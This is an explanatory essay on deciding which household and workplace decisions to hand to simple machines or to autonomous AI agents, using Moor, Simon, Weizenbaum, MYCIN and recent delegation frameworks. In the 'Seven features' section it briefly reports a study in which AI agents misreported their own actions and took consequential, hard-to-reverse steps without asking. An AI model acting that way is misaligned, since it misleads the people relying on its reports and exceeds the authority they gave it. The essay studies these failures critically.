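# Which decisions to hand to simple algorithms and which to autonomous systems

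## What it means for a machine to decide

People delegate a decision to a machine when they let it settle something that a person would otherwise have settled. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. A thermostat, for example, decides when to heat a house without anyone confirming the decision. Since the 1950s, people have also delegated decisions to computers in payroll, stock control, medicine and driving, and some software can now take a request in ordinary language, work out the steps and carry them out. Engineers, regulators and families with an ageing parent must make practical judgements about which decisions to delegate and to what sort of machine.

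### Five machines in one home

In an imagined household, an older woman lives alone with a thermostat, a pill dispenser, a robot vacuum, a general-purpose robot and a software agent that handles her messages and payments. Her daughter lives in another town and helps with the settings.

| Machine | What it senses | What it can choose between | Who fixed its goal | Whether it changes with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
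| Thermostat | Air temperature in the hall | Heating on or off | The resident, who set 20 °C | No |
| Pill dispenser | The time; whether she has emptied the tray | Releasing a dose, holding it, sounding an alarm | Her doctor, through a schedule that the pharmacist entered | No |
| Robot vacuum | Bumps, drops in the floor, a camera image | Routes, going round an object or over it, returning to charge | The maker; the resident picks rooms and hours | Its map changes; its rules do not |
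| General-purpose robot | Sight, sound, the force on its hands | The order of steps in a job, how to grip, where to put things, when to stop | The resident, by spoken requests | It stores facts about the home, and the maker updates its software |
| Software agent | Messages, calendar, bank balance | Replying, filing, forwarding, paying, refusing, asking | The resident and her daughter, in a few sentences of instruction | It keeps notes on past dealings, and the provider updates its software |

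The thermostat and the dispenser are fixed-rule systems. Someone wrote down the response to each input in advance, and use does not alter it. The vacuum moves by the same sort of rules, but it recognises a cable or a sock with a trained model, a program whose responses come from data (here, a large stock of labelled photographs) rather than written rules. There is no written rule for what a sock looks like, so nobody can look up how the vacuum will classify an odd one. A trained model does not have to keep learning once it is in use. This vacuum's model was finished when it left the factory, and only the map changes from week to week.

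The robot and the software agent are autonomous agents because each chooses its own steps towards a goal, acts on the world and adjusts to what happens. Some looser definitions of an agent include a thermostat, which also senses and acts, but the stricter definition requires the machine to choose its own steps. The robot and the software agent use trained models, as the vacuum's recogniser does. The recogniser only produces a label, while the two agents act on their models' output and respond to the result. For example, if the bank rejects a payment the software agent has made, the agent tries something else.

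The goals also get vaguer down the table. The thermostat's goal is a number, but "keep the bills paid" doesn't specify which bills are genuine, which can wait, or what to do when the account runs low. Whoever gives that instruction delegates those decisions along with the payments.

### What counts as deciding

One can reasonably doubt that any of these machines decides anything. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) responded to this doubt by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means just selecting a course of action, as someone does when asked to pick any card in a card trick. The broad sense also includes investigating the possible courses, weighing them against each other and choosing on that basis. In these terms, sceptics hold that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does.

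Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. No known method guaranteed at least a draw, and Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. So the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x represented a feature of the board and each w was that feature's weight. The program played many games, some against itself, and used them to adjust the weights and try other features from a stored set. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. Moor considered this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense, since the program found the available moves, evaluated them and chose one based on the evaluation. He wanted a long record against varied opponents before anyone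 called it competent at deciding.

By this test the thermostat decides only in the narrow sense. The software agent decides in the broad sense when it compares an invoice with last year's and checks the balance before paying. The pill dispenser decides only in the narrow sense, but a doctor did the investigating and weighing weeks earlier and left the machine only the moment of release. A broad decision can therefore be spread over several people and a machine, and an account of what the machine decides has to include what others settled beforehand.

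Moor also considered the objection that deciding requires consciousness. He replied that people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, so awareness of deciding cannot be essential to it. This reply is weaker than he made it sound, because a distracted driver is still conscious, and a critic could hold that only conscious beings decide, whether or not they attend to each decision. The answer matters little for delegation, because the payment leaves the account whether or not the machine counts as deciding.

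Moor's reply to a third objection matters more. The objection is that people decide and merely use computers to do it, and Moor answered that this confuses the power to make a decision with the ability to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can give a computer power in the same way, and Moor wrote, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

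A machine can have power or ability without the other. Moor describes MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for patients with bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN had some ability but no power, because the physician who asked for its advice still chose the treatment. The pill dispenser has the power to release a tablet but no ability to judge whether the patient should still take it.

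A machine's competence is how well it makes a given kind of decision, as shown by tests or a record. Its authority is what people permit it to decide, whatever its competence. Both differ from its level of autonomy, which is how much it does without a person's involvement and is described by the role left to the person. A claim that "the computer decided" can hide a gap between competence and authority. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority. People chose to dismiss a fifth of the workforce and to use seniority as the test.

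### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, divided managers' decisions into programmed and nonprogrammed ones. A programmed decision is repetitive, and the organisation has a set procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision is novel and unstructured, so someone must work out how to approach it before working out the answer. Some programmed decisions are still fairly complex, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*.

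They don't need a computer either. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, an essay of the mid-1960s, describe how a large manufacturer prepared its payroll before it had one. The firm specified the steps, their order and who would do each, so the task was programmed even though people did all of it. They also describe how decisions move between the two kinds. A new problem often enters a firm at the top in an ill-defined form. Managers work on it and, if it is going to recur, pass it down in a more definite form. The same happened with the resident's tablets. Choosing a drug and a dose for a patient with her particular history took a doctor's judgement. Once the doctor had fixed a schedule, a box with a clock could release a tablet at eight each morning.

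Simon expected computers to become capable of both kinds of decision. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his prediction that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He did not conclude that they would, because the division of work would depend on comparative advantage, that is, on where the machines' lead over people was relatively largest. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling grievances, with decisions of equal quality. Then the computers should do the investing and the executives should hear the grievances, even though the computers are faster at both. Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts reproduces another passage from 1960 in which Simon lists "some kinds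 of nonprogrammed problem solving" among the work where people would keep their greatest advantage.

His prediction was wrong about the date. Klahr and Leavitt found that computers had taken over much routine work at lower levels but had barely changed the jobs of top managers. In 2002, seventeen years after the predicted date, Langlois still considered open-ended problem solving a human strength. The prediction has proved more accurate about the direction of change, since a software agent that answers a letter for which no procedure exists is making a nonprogrammed decision.

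Simon's argument assumes equal quality, which the daughter in the household cannot do, because she does not know whether the agent judges an unusual bill as well as she would. Speed would not make up for money sent to the wrong person. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, allowed more for such concerns. It argued that as the technical obstacles fell, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the "economic and other consequences" of the change.

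### Two separate scales

The first thing to measure is the complexity of the machine, which ranges from fixed-rule systems through trained models to autonomous agents. The second is how difficult the decision is to get right and how much is at stake if it goes wrong. Part of the difficulty is whether anyone can readily class the result as correct or incorrect, which Moor called the difference between clear and fuzzy standards. A decision ranks high on this second scale when mistakes are both likely and serious. Choosing a birthday card for a grandchild can be hard, but it ranks low because a poor choice does little harm.

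A position on one scale does not fix the position on the other, and the home has an example of every combination.

A thermostat is a simple machine that makes an easy decision. If it turns the heating on half an hour late on a mild evening, the resident feels slightly cold and turns the dial.

The dispenser is just as simple, and on most mornings its decision is easy too. But one morning she has been vomiting since midnight and has drunk almost nothing. A doctor or pharmacist should now decide whether she takes her blood-pressure tablet, but the dispenser releases it at eight o'clock as usual. Langlois uses the example of a steam locomotive, which works very well once someone has prepared the ground and laid the track, but in exchange cannot cope with unprepared ground. The doctor, the pharmacist and the daughter did similar preparation for the dispenser, but it did not cover this illness,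 which the dispenser has no sensor to detect.

With the general-purpose robot the positions are reversed. Recognising a wet cup and lifting it without breaking it takes a very complicated machine, but deciding which shelf the cup goes on is trivial, and a wrong choice costs the resident a moment's search. (The path the robot takes across the kitchen while carrying the cup is another decision, and a more serious one, because she may be standing in the way.)

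The software agent can face a hard decision. For example, a message might arrive from an unknown number, with the sender claiming to be its user's grandson and saying he has lost his phone and needs two thousand pounds by tonight. If the agent pays a fraudster, she may never get the money back. The agent can search her old messages, compare the style, check the balance and give sensible reasons for paying or refusing. This counts as deciding in Moor's broad sense, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell a grandson from a fraudster.

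When choosing what to delegate, it is better to start by describing the decision, because a simple machine does not make a decision routine and a capable one does not make it safe to delegate. The next question is whether people should keep the decision however competent the machine is, as Moor thought they should keep the choice of basic goals and values. If they need not keep it, the next step is to find the simplest machine that will do, trying fixed rules before machines that learn, and to set the point at which the machine must get human input. The person supervising the machine then needs a role they can actually perform, and the machine's authority should change as its record lengthens and people come to depend on it.

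## Describing the decision before choosing the machine

An instruction to tidy the hall, like "keep the bills paid", hands over several decisions, including where to stand an umbrella and whether an envelope on the floor is rubbish. Someone has to describe each decision separately to see how much they differ.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, provides a useful starting list of eleven task characteristics that affect how to delegate a task. Complexity, duration, cost and resource requirements mostly affect which machine could do the work. The other seven are criticality (how much harm a failure does), uncertainty, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task takes) and subjectivity. The paper is a design proposal, mainly for networks of AI agents that pass work to one another, and it reports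 no experiment. Most of the list still suits a household if uncertainty and constraints are combined into how well specified the decision is, but who bears the consequences needs to be added.

### Seven features

A decision is well specified when someone can write down in advance what would count as getting it right. "Heat the hall to 20 °C" meets that test, but "throw away the rubbish" does not. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tried to measure how much paid work a software agent could take over. They had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks, then weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. About 35% of working time went on tasks that an agent could at least partly do, but only 2.5% went on tasks that it could finish when given just the goal and access. They argue that this gap depends on the task as well as the quality of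 the model, and in particular on whether anyone can state the task as a goal. The models' ratings are weak evidence about any single task, although a blind human rating of 300 tasks largely agreed with them.

Someone also has to be able to check the result without relying on the machine's own account. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, drew 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts about AI agents, and in about 10% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. To confirm that the software agent paid the gas bill, the resident therefore needs a bank statement rather than a message from the agent. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure, and the kinds these users judged most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These are impressions, mostly from people who work in software or research, but they are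 a reason not to assume that the family would spot a serious mistake quickly.

Severity and reversibility need separate scores. Blocking the resident's bank card by mistake could leave her stranded at a till, but a phone call would fix it. Shredding an old photograph costs nothing, but nobody can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. After a failure, they would let another agent retry a reversible step, but work on an irreversible, critical step must stop or go to a person. In the Reddit collection, 4.2% of the failures involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. That figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people choose what to post about.

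A machine may get a decision wrong if it lacks context, but supplying that context gives it a great deal of information about the resident. For example, the robot has to read her papers to tell a prescription from a flyer. Personal preference is easier to deal with when she can state it once. Room temperature is entirely a matter of taste, but she can choose a number on a dial and a thermostat can maintain it. She has no similar setting for whether she feels like having lunch with a particular friend on Thursday.

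The last feature is who bears the consequences. In the household, the daughter writes some of the software agent's instructions, but the resident loses the money if those instructions are bad. The person choosing how much to delegate may then accept a risk that falls on someone else. The law can also limit who may make a decision. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat accountability as a separate barrier. Their example is a radiology report, which a model can help write but a licensed radiologist must sign.

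### Clear and fuzzy standards

How to check a decision depends on what kind of standard applies to it. A bet on a horse race has a clear standard in Moor's sense, because the horse either wins or loses. After enough bets in varied conditions, anyone can count how often the bettor was right, and that record matters much more than whether she can explain her picks.

A professor grades essays by a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count how many of the grades were correct, because nothing happens afterwards to settle whether an essay deserved a B. But the professor can give reasons for the B, and a colleague can check them against the essay, which makes up for the missing count. Reasons also matter under a clear standard when there is no track record or nobody trusts it, as in any household on the day a new machine arrives.

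Moor's example of a computer working under a fuzzy standard was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for infections. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician could judge its advice without knowing its overall record.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) shows what a record looks like when experts disagree. The study collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, the top score, though a machine that added up bills correctly 65% of the time would be useless. The five faculty specialists averaged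 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. In one case four specialists chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while four others wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The study also judged prescriptions by a clear standard, whether the drugs would have worked against the microbe that turned out to be responsible. MYCIN's prescriptions met it in all ten cases, and so did those of the treating physicians. But the physicians had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A prescriber could meet this standard by giving every patient every drug. The household could make the same mistake by judging its software agent only on late bills, since the agent could avoid them by paying every demand immediately.

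Current agents' reasons are harder to use than MYCIN's, which came from the rules it had applied. A language model can write a persuasive justification, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that it does not always match what happened inside the model. The daughter can still check the facts in the justification, such as whether an invoice matches last year's, but she can't rely on it to explain why the agent paid.

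### Two published decision tables

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, short for Human–AI Integration Framework, turned features like these into a lookup table for teams, chiefly in software. A team scores the task on structure, verifiability and the consequence of an error, and scores the AI on the capability it has shown at that particular type of task. An AI that has never done the task counts as unproven, however good it is at other things, and it can move up only on evidence from closely supervised work. The scores lead to one of four tiers:

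- Tier 1: a person does the work with help from the AI.
- Tier 2: the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it before use.
- Tier 3: the AI produces the work and a person checks a sample afterwards.
- Tier 4: the AI works alone within limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

| Task and AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
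| High structure, high verifiability, mature AI | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High structure, high verifiability, established AI | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High structure, medium verifiability, established AI | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium structure, medium verifiability, established AI | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium structure, medium verifiability, emerging AI | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
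| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven AI | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, describes a decision by only two properties, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how much harm a wrong answer would do, including how hard that harm would be to reverse. The briefing illustrates the four combinations of high and low ambiguity and risk with examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company.

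| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate. AI picks out the customers for a marketing campaign. | Consequential: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions. AI upgrades a customer's plan. |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: AI produces options and people choose. AI writes campaign ideas. | Strategic: people decide, with analysis from AI. AI advises on balancing demand and capacity in the network. |

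The evidence behind both tables is thin. Bara drew on earlier research into automation and quality control, and he demonstrated the framework on an invented software team. He calls his thresholds reasoned estimates and leaves field tests to future work. In his scenario, the team departs from the matrix by putting user documentation in Tier 2. It rates the AI as emerging at this work, with medium verifiability and medium consequences, but the only row for an emerging AI gives Tier 1. The documents then need heavy revision, and the team moves the work down to Tier 1.

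MIT CISR's matrix rests on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies (the note under its figure gives 29). The briefing reports that One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, but it does not give the share of answers that were right. MIT CISR also did not test whether companies that follow the matrix make fewer mistakes than others, so the interviews are better evidence of what companies do than of what works.

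The tables differ most on decisions that are well defined but have serious consequences if wrong. Under Bara's matrix, a person reviews every such output, even from a mature AI. MIT CISR would let the AI act within limits while people watch for exceptions. For the resident's electricity bill, Bara would have the resident approve each payment, because she counts financial errors as high in consequence, while MIT CISR would let the software agent pay. MIT CISR's answer is better here, provided the agent can pay only the known supplier and only up to a cap, because the cap limits what the resident can lose.

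But limits work only against errors that somebody foresaw and the machine can detect. No limit on the dose would have stopped the dispenser on the morning the resident was ill. Bara's caution fits that case better, although most households could not afford a daily review by a pharmacist. A cheaper version is a button marked "unwell" that the resident can press to hold the dose.

They also differ over hard decisions with high stakes, where Bara would keep AI out altogether and MIT CISR would use it for analysis. When a stranger claims to be the resident's grandson, the agent would help her by looking up the number her grandson normally calls from, as long as it had no power to send money.

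### Ten decisions in one home

The table below applies the seven features to the household. The scores are judgements about this one resident, and no study has tested them.

| Decision | Well specified? | Checkable? | Severity of an error | Reversible? | Context needed | Personal preference | Who bears an error | First placement and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating the hall to 20 °C | Yes | Yes | Low; high in a hard frost | Yes, if someone notices | Low | High, but set as a number | Resident | Thermostat alone, with a low-temperature alarm: she has already made the choice that matters |
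| Cleaning route | Yes | Yes | Low; high if she trips over the vacuum | A missed patch, yes; a fall, no | Low | Low | Resident | Vacuum alone, at hours when she is out or sitting down: a missed patch can wait |
| Shelf for a clean cup | Mostly | Yes | Low | Yes | Low | Some | Resident | Robot alone: moving the cup takes seconds |
| Throwing away a paper found on the floor | No | Not once it has gone | Usually low, sometimes high | Until the bin collection | High | High | Resident | Robot puts it in a tray and she decides: keeping it costs almost nothing |
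| Releasing the scheduled tablet | Yes | Release, yes; swallowing, no | High | No | Low; high if she is ill | Low | Resident | Dispenser, with an "unwell" button: a doctor chose the dose, but the machine cannot detect illness |
| What to do about a missed tablet | Partly | Late, if at all | High | No | High | Low | Resident | Pharmacist: the answer depends on the drug, the delay and her health |
| Calling an ambulance | Partly | Yes, on arrival | High if nobody calls; low if the call was needless | A needless call, yes; a missed one, no | High | Some | Resident; other patients who need the crew | Robot asks her and calls if she does not answer: delay is the greater danger |
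| Paying the usual electricity bill | Yes | Yes, on the bank statement | Low under a cap | Usually | Low | Low | Resident | Software agent, to the known supplier and up to a cap: the possible loss is small |
| Sending money to a "grandson" on a new number | No | Yes, by ringing his old number | High | Rarely | High | High | Resident | Resident, after she has rung him: the agent cannot tell who is writing |
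| Answering a lunch invitation | No | Only by her | Low | Partly | High | High | Resident and her friend | Agent drafts and she sends: only she knows whether she wants to go |

It is better to start with severity and reversibility than to add up the scores. The scheduled tablet does well on specification and preference, but that does not offset an error that is both serious and irreversible. If an error would be minor and reversible, as with the cup, the machine can usually go ahead and the other features matter little. If an error would be serious or irreversible, the next step is to look for an easy way to change that. The tray does this for the paper by making an irreversible decision reversible, without making the robot any better at recognising prescriptions.

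The ambulance decision has about the same severity score as the missed-tablet decision, but the robot gets much more authority over the ambulance because waiting for approval can be dangerous. If the resident has collapsed and the robot waits for her daughter to answer the phone, the delay may cause the harm that human approval was supposed to prevent. With the missed tablet, there is usually time to ring the pharmacist. Who should decide therefore depends on what could happen during the delay as well as on the severity score.

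### Rare cases and hidden decisions

The most common way to misuse such a table is to call a decision routine because it happens often. Suppose the software agent handles 600 payment requests a year, and two are frauds for £2,000 each. If it paid every request without checking, it would be right 99.7% of the time and lose £4,000. Its record would look excellent because nearly all the requests are ordinary bills. Bara's capability score has this weakness because it depends on an error rate for a whole type of task.

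In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by treating routineness and consequences as separate attributes of the situation. In one of their examples, an AI inspects the paint on parts in a car factory. It passes or rejects familiar parts by itself, but when a new kind of part arrives, a person controls its decisions until it proves reliable on that part. They also suggest that a system should detect when a case falls outside its knowledge and hand back some of its authority. That works only if the system can tell that the case is new. A fraudulent invoice is made to look like an ordinary one, so the agent may not detect anything unusual.

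For the household, a narrower description is safer. "Pay bills" covers fraudulent requests as well as genuine ones, while "Pay the electricity company, at the account it has always used, up to £150 a month" excludes most of the fraudulent ones, which are left for a person to decide. The severity score should describe a plausible bad case rather than a typical one, so heating the hall is rated "high" because of hard frosts.

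The second mistake is to give one score to a task that contains several decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in an AI agent, included a task in which the agent drafted an email to a professor and then sent it. The student can rewrite the draft but cannot recall the sent email, so no single score for reversibility would fit both steps. The missed tablet also involves several decisions. A sensor can detect that the tray is still full, but a pharmacist is needed to judge whether a late dose is safe. Telling the daughter raises a question of privacy, and the resident may have strong views about it.

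Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, split a hospital discharge into tasks with different levels of autonomy. The software can read the patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It can draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them, and it can never sign the discharge order. Because the clinician signs the order, the design is compatible with their general test, which rules out an agent where actions are irreversible or high in stakes. They developed the design with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it in use.

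Tomašev and colleagues would keep dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. They accept that for short, simple, low-stakes work, dividing and checking can take more effort than the task is worth. Putting away a cup, for example, doesn't need a separate analysis of each step. Scoring each part separately can also miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined. If the agent can make any purchase under £50, forty purchases of £45 would all pass, and the resident would lose £1,800. She needs a limit on the month's total as well as on each purchase.

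## Decisions that people should keep

In the household table, people kept a decision mostly because the machine would handle it badly or because a mistake would do too much harm. Better machines would weaken both reasons. Suppose the software agent became better than the resident at telling her grandson from a fraudster, and better than a pharmacist at advising on a missed tablet. Some philosophers and computer scientists think certain decisions should stay with people even then, though they disagree about which ones and why.

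### Weizenbaum's case against computer judges

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this view partly through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's words back into questions. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, reports that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program. He worried that users were getting a pretence of sympathy instead of a conversation that could have changed both people in it.

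In his 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence turned out to be possible. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so someone can eventually program it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning each into a number. Samuel's checkers program decided, because it scored every position and picked the highest. The resident is choosing when she weighs an afternoon with a friend against an afternoon's rest, and she needs no common unit for company and sleep.

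Weizenbaum's main examples were judges and psychiatrists. He accepted that computers could do the work of both, and even that some of their decisions might be correct. But he objected that computers would always reach those decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In 1972 he had argued, more practically, that if no human is responsible for a computer's output, nobody affected by it has any basis for challenging it.

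Weizenbaum compared computers to people from another culture, whose grounds for a decision may not suit the place where they make it. Moor thought this argument confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, since an outsider can learn. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in a community without modern medicine, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it can never have one.

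Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. It could refer to the computer's internal workings or to the reasons it gives, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. Judges and psychiatrists work under fuzzy standards, so people would have to assess a computer in those roles largely by its reasons. Moor could imagine a computer giving excellent reasons, from detailed legal precedents to a better theory of mental illness, but he thought evidence would have to settle whether one ever would.

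This answers anyone who thinks that a computer's judgements must be poor. But Weizenbaum had already granted that some would be correct, so showing that computers could become competent does not answer his objection. He needed to explain what is wrong with a computer's decision when it is correct. In the passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum asserts that something is wrong but doesn't explain what. Later writers have tried to explain it.

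### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor considered three general rules for keeping decisions with people and found a counterexample to each.

Moor considered a rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He saw its appeal, since people enjoy running their own lives. Someone's life would be worse if a computer decided which shoe they should put on first in the morning, even if it decided competently. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than doctors' did, he thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, however much people wanted to decide themselves.

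Handing a decision to a computer could be worth some loss in quality, even when people would decide more competently, if it spares them boredom or danger. Moor's examples were tedious factory work and long space voyages. The robot vacuum is a domestic example, because the resident would clean the corners better but doesn't want to spend her morning doing it.

The rule Moor found most reasonable was that people should always be able to override a computer, but he offered a counterexample. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever someone took back the wheel, he thought it would be right to prevent passengers from overriding the computer.

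The driving example is hypothetical, and it gives a reason to stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel at speed, but not to stop a city from withdrawing the cars next month if they start to crash. A community can give up the power to override a machine's individual decisions and still keep the power to take away its authority. The resident might agree that her dispenser should stay locked between doses, because she once took two by mistake, but she and her doctor should still be able to get rid of the dispenser.

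Since all three rules have exceptions, Moor recommended judging each use of a computer by how well it served people's goals and values. The only decision he would never give to a computer was what those basic goals and values should be and how to rank them. His examples were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. People judge every other decision by these standards, so if a computer rewrote them, nobody would have a further standard for checking it. People want computers to work for human ends, so it would make no sense to let one put the welfare of computers above that of humans.

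He admitted that this prohibits very little, because people seldom change their basic values. In the household, it means that the resident must decide how much she values staying in her own home compared with avoiding falls. If she ranks independence first, the robot can work out how to make the stairs safer. It should not stop bringing her walking stick on the grounds that she would be safest in a chair.

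### Values inside ordinary decisions

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone could follow Moor's prohibition on letting computers choose values. She suggests that this is impossible because values are part of the decisions that computers already make.

A sum for the software agent shows how this happens. Suppose a message asks for money, and the agent estimates the probability p that it is a fraud. Paying a fraudster loses an amount L. Turning away a genuine request does harm that the resident would rate at c. On average, refusing is better when

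p × L > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (L + c).

If L is £2,000 and the resident rates the harm of turning away her real grandson, c, at only £20, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%. If she rates that harm at £500, the agent should pay unless the chance of fraud is above 20%. The agent can't act without some value for c. If the resident never provides one, the developer or the training data has in effect set it for her, and she may never find out what it is.

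In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka gives the example of a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each applicant accurately, so it sets the system to reject some people who would have repaid. She also discusses COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict who will reoffend. It wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly marked white people as low risk more often than Black people. Its owner disputes many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much of the dispute depends on which definition of fairness one uses. More data could not settle which definition to use, because that is a disagreement about values.

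Johnson's objection rules out leaving all value judgements to people and only the facts to machines. Moor's conclusion can still hold in a weaker form, because people can find the judgements that matter most, make them deliberately and change them later. For the agent, that means asking the resident, before it handles any money, which mistake she would mind more.

*What machines shouldn't do*, another philosophical paper, argues for a stricter rule, that machines should not make evaluative judgements at all, partly because nobody can measure how well they make them and partly because a machine that evaluates can change people's values. Both are real concerns, especially for a system that advises millions of people. But the rule is too broad for a home, where it would stop the agent from choosing even a birthday card that the resident will see before it is posted.

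### The responsibility gap

Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody answers for a computer's output became a separate research topic in the 2000s. In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that the usual way of deciding who is to blame for an accident does not work for learning machines.

A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of a machine passes control to the user by describing in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects that.

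Neither the user nor the maker fully controls a machine that changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop around a flat because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The parents did not tell it to gallop, and the maker neither programmed it to gallop nor could have predicted what it would learn in that home. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors in order to work, and these cannot be blamed on a design fault. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to take responsibility for everything they do. He thinks society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

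In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew a stricter conclusion for war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers built it to choose for itself, the commander did not order the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, because anything less treats the enemy like vermin. He therefore considered it wrong to use an autonomous weapon that leaves nobody answerable.

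One of his comparisons shows that simple machines raise the same problem. He suggested that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. A mine is a very simple machine that explodes under pressure, whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

Champagne and Tonkens reply, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that military responsibility is already spread along a chain of command, so we need not find one person who controlled the final act. Moor argued in 1979 that computers may cause harm but are not morally or legally responsible for it. The people who use them therefore have a duty to keep asking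 what evidence there is that the computer is competent, and why it is better than a person for the job.

These replies work best for decisions about whether to use a machine. Parents who buy a heavy robot that learns new ways to move can't predict each movement, but they can foresee that it might hit a toddler. People already answer for dogs and employees whose actions they can't predict in detail. Matthias himself allowed that a maker might be responsible if it sold lifts that learn and didn't warn buyers of the dangers. The replies may not settle cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. Insurance can pay for the injury, but the child's parents may want someone to blame, and there may be nobody who deserves it, as in many accidents without machines.

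The gap is a good reason to settle who is responsible before delegating. If the daughter gives the software agent access to the bank account, she should know whether she, her mother, the bank or the provider would bear a loss. Having the daughter promise to cover any loss would be unfair if she could not limit what the agent spent, and the promise would be of little use to her mother if the daughter could not repay the money.

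### Correct decisions that nobody makes

Susienka argues that when a decision deeply affects someone's life, that person is owed a human being who understands what is at stake, makes the decision and tells them about it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". Her examples include sentencing someone to life in prison and refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. Even if experts agreed that an AI had reached the right answer, she argues, the person affected would have been denied a kind of respect. People who hand over such decisions also lose practice in making them.

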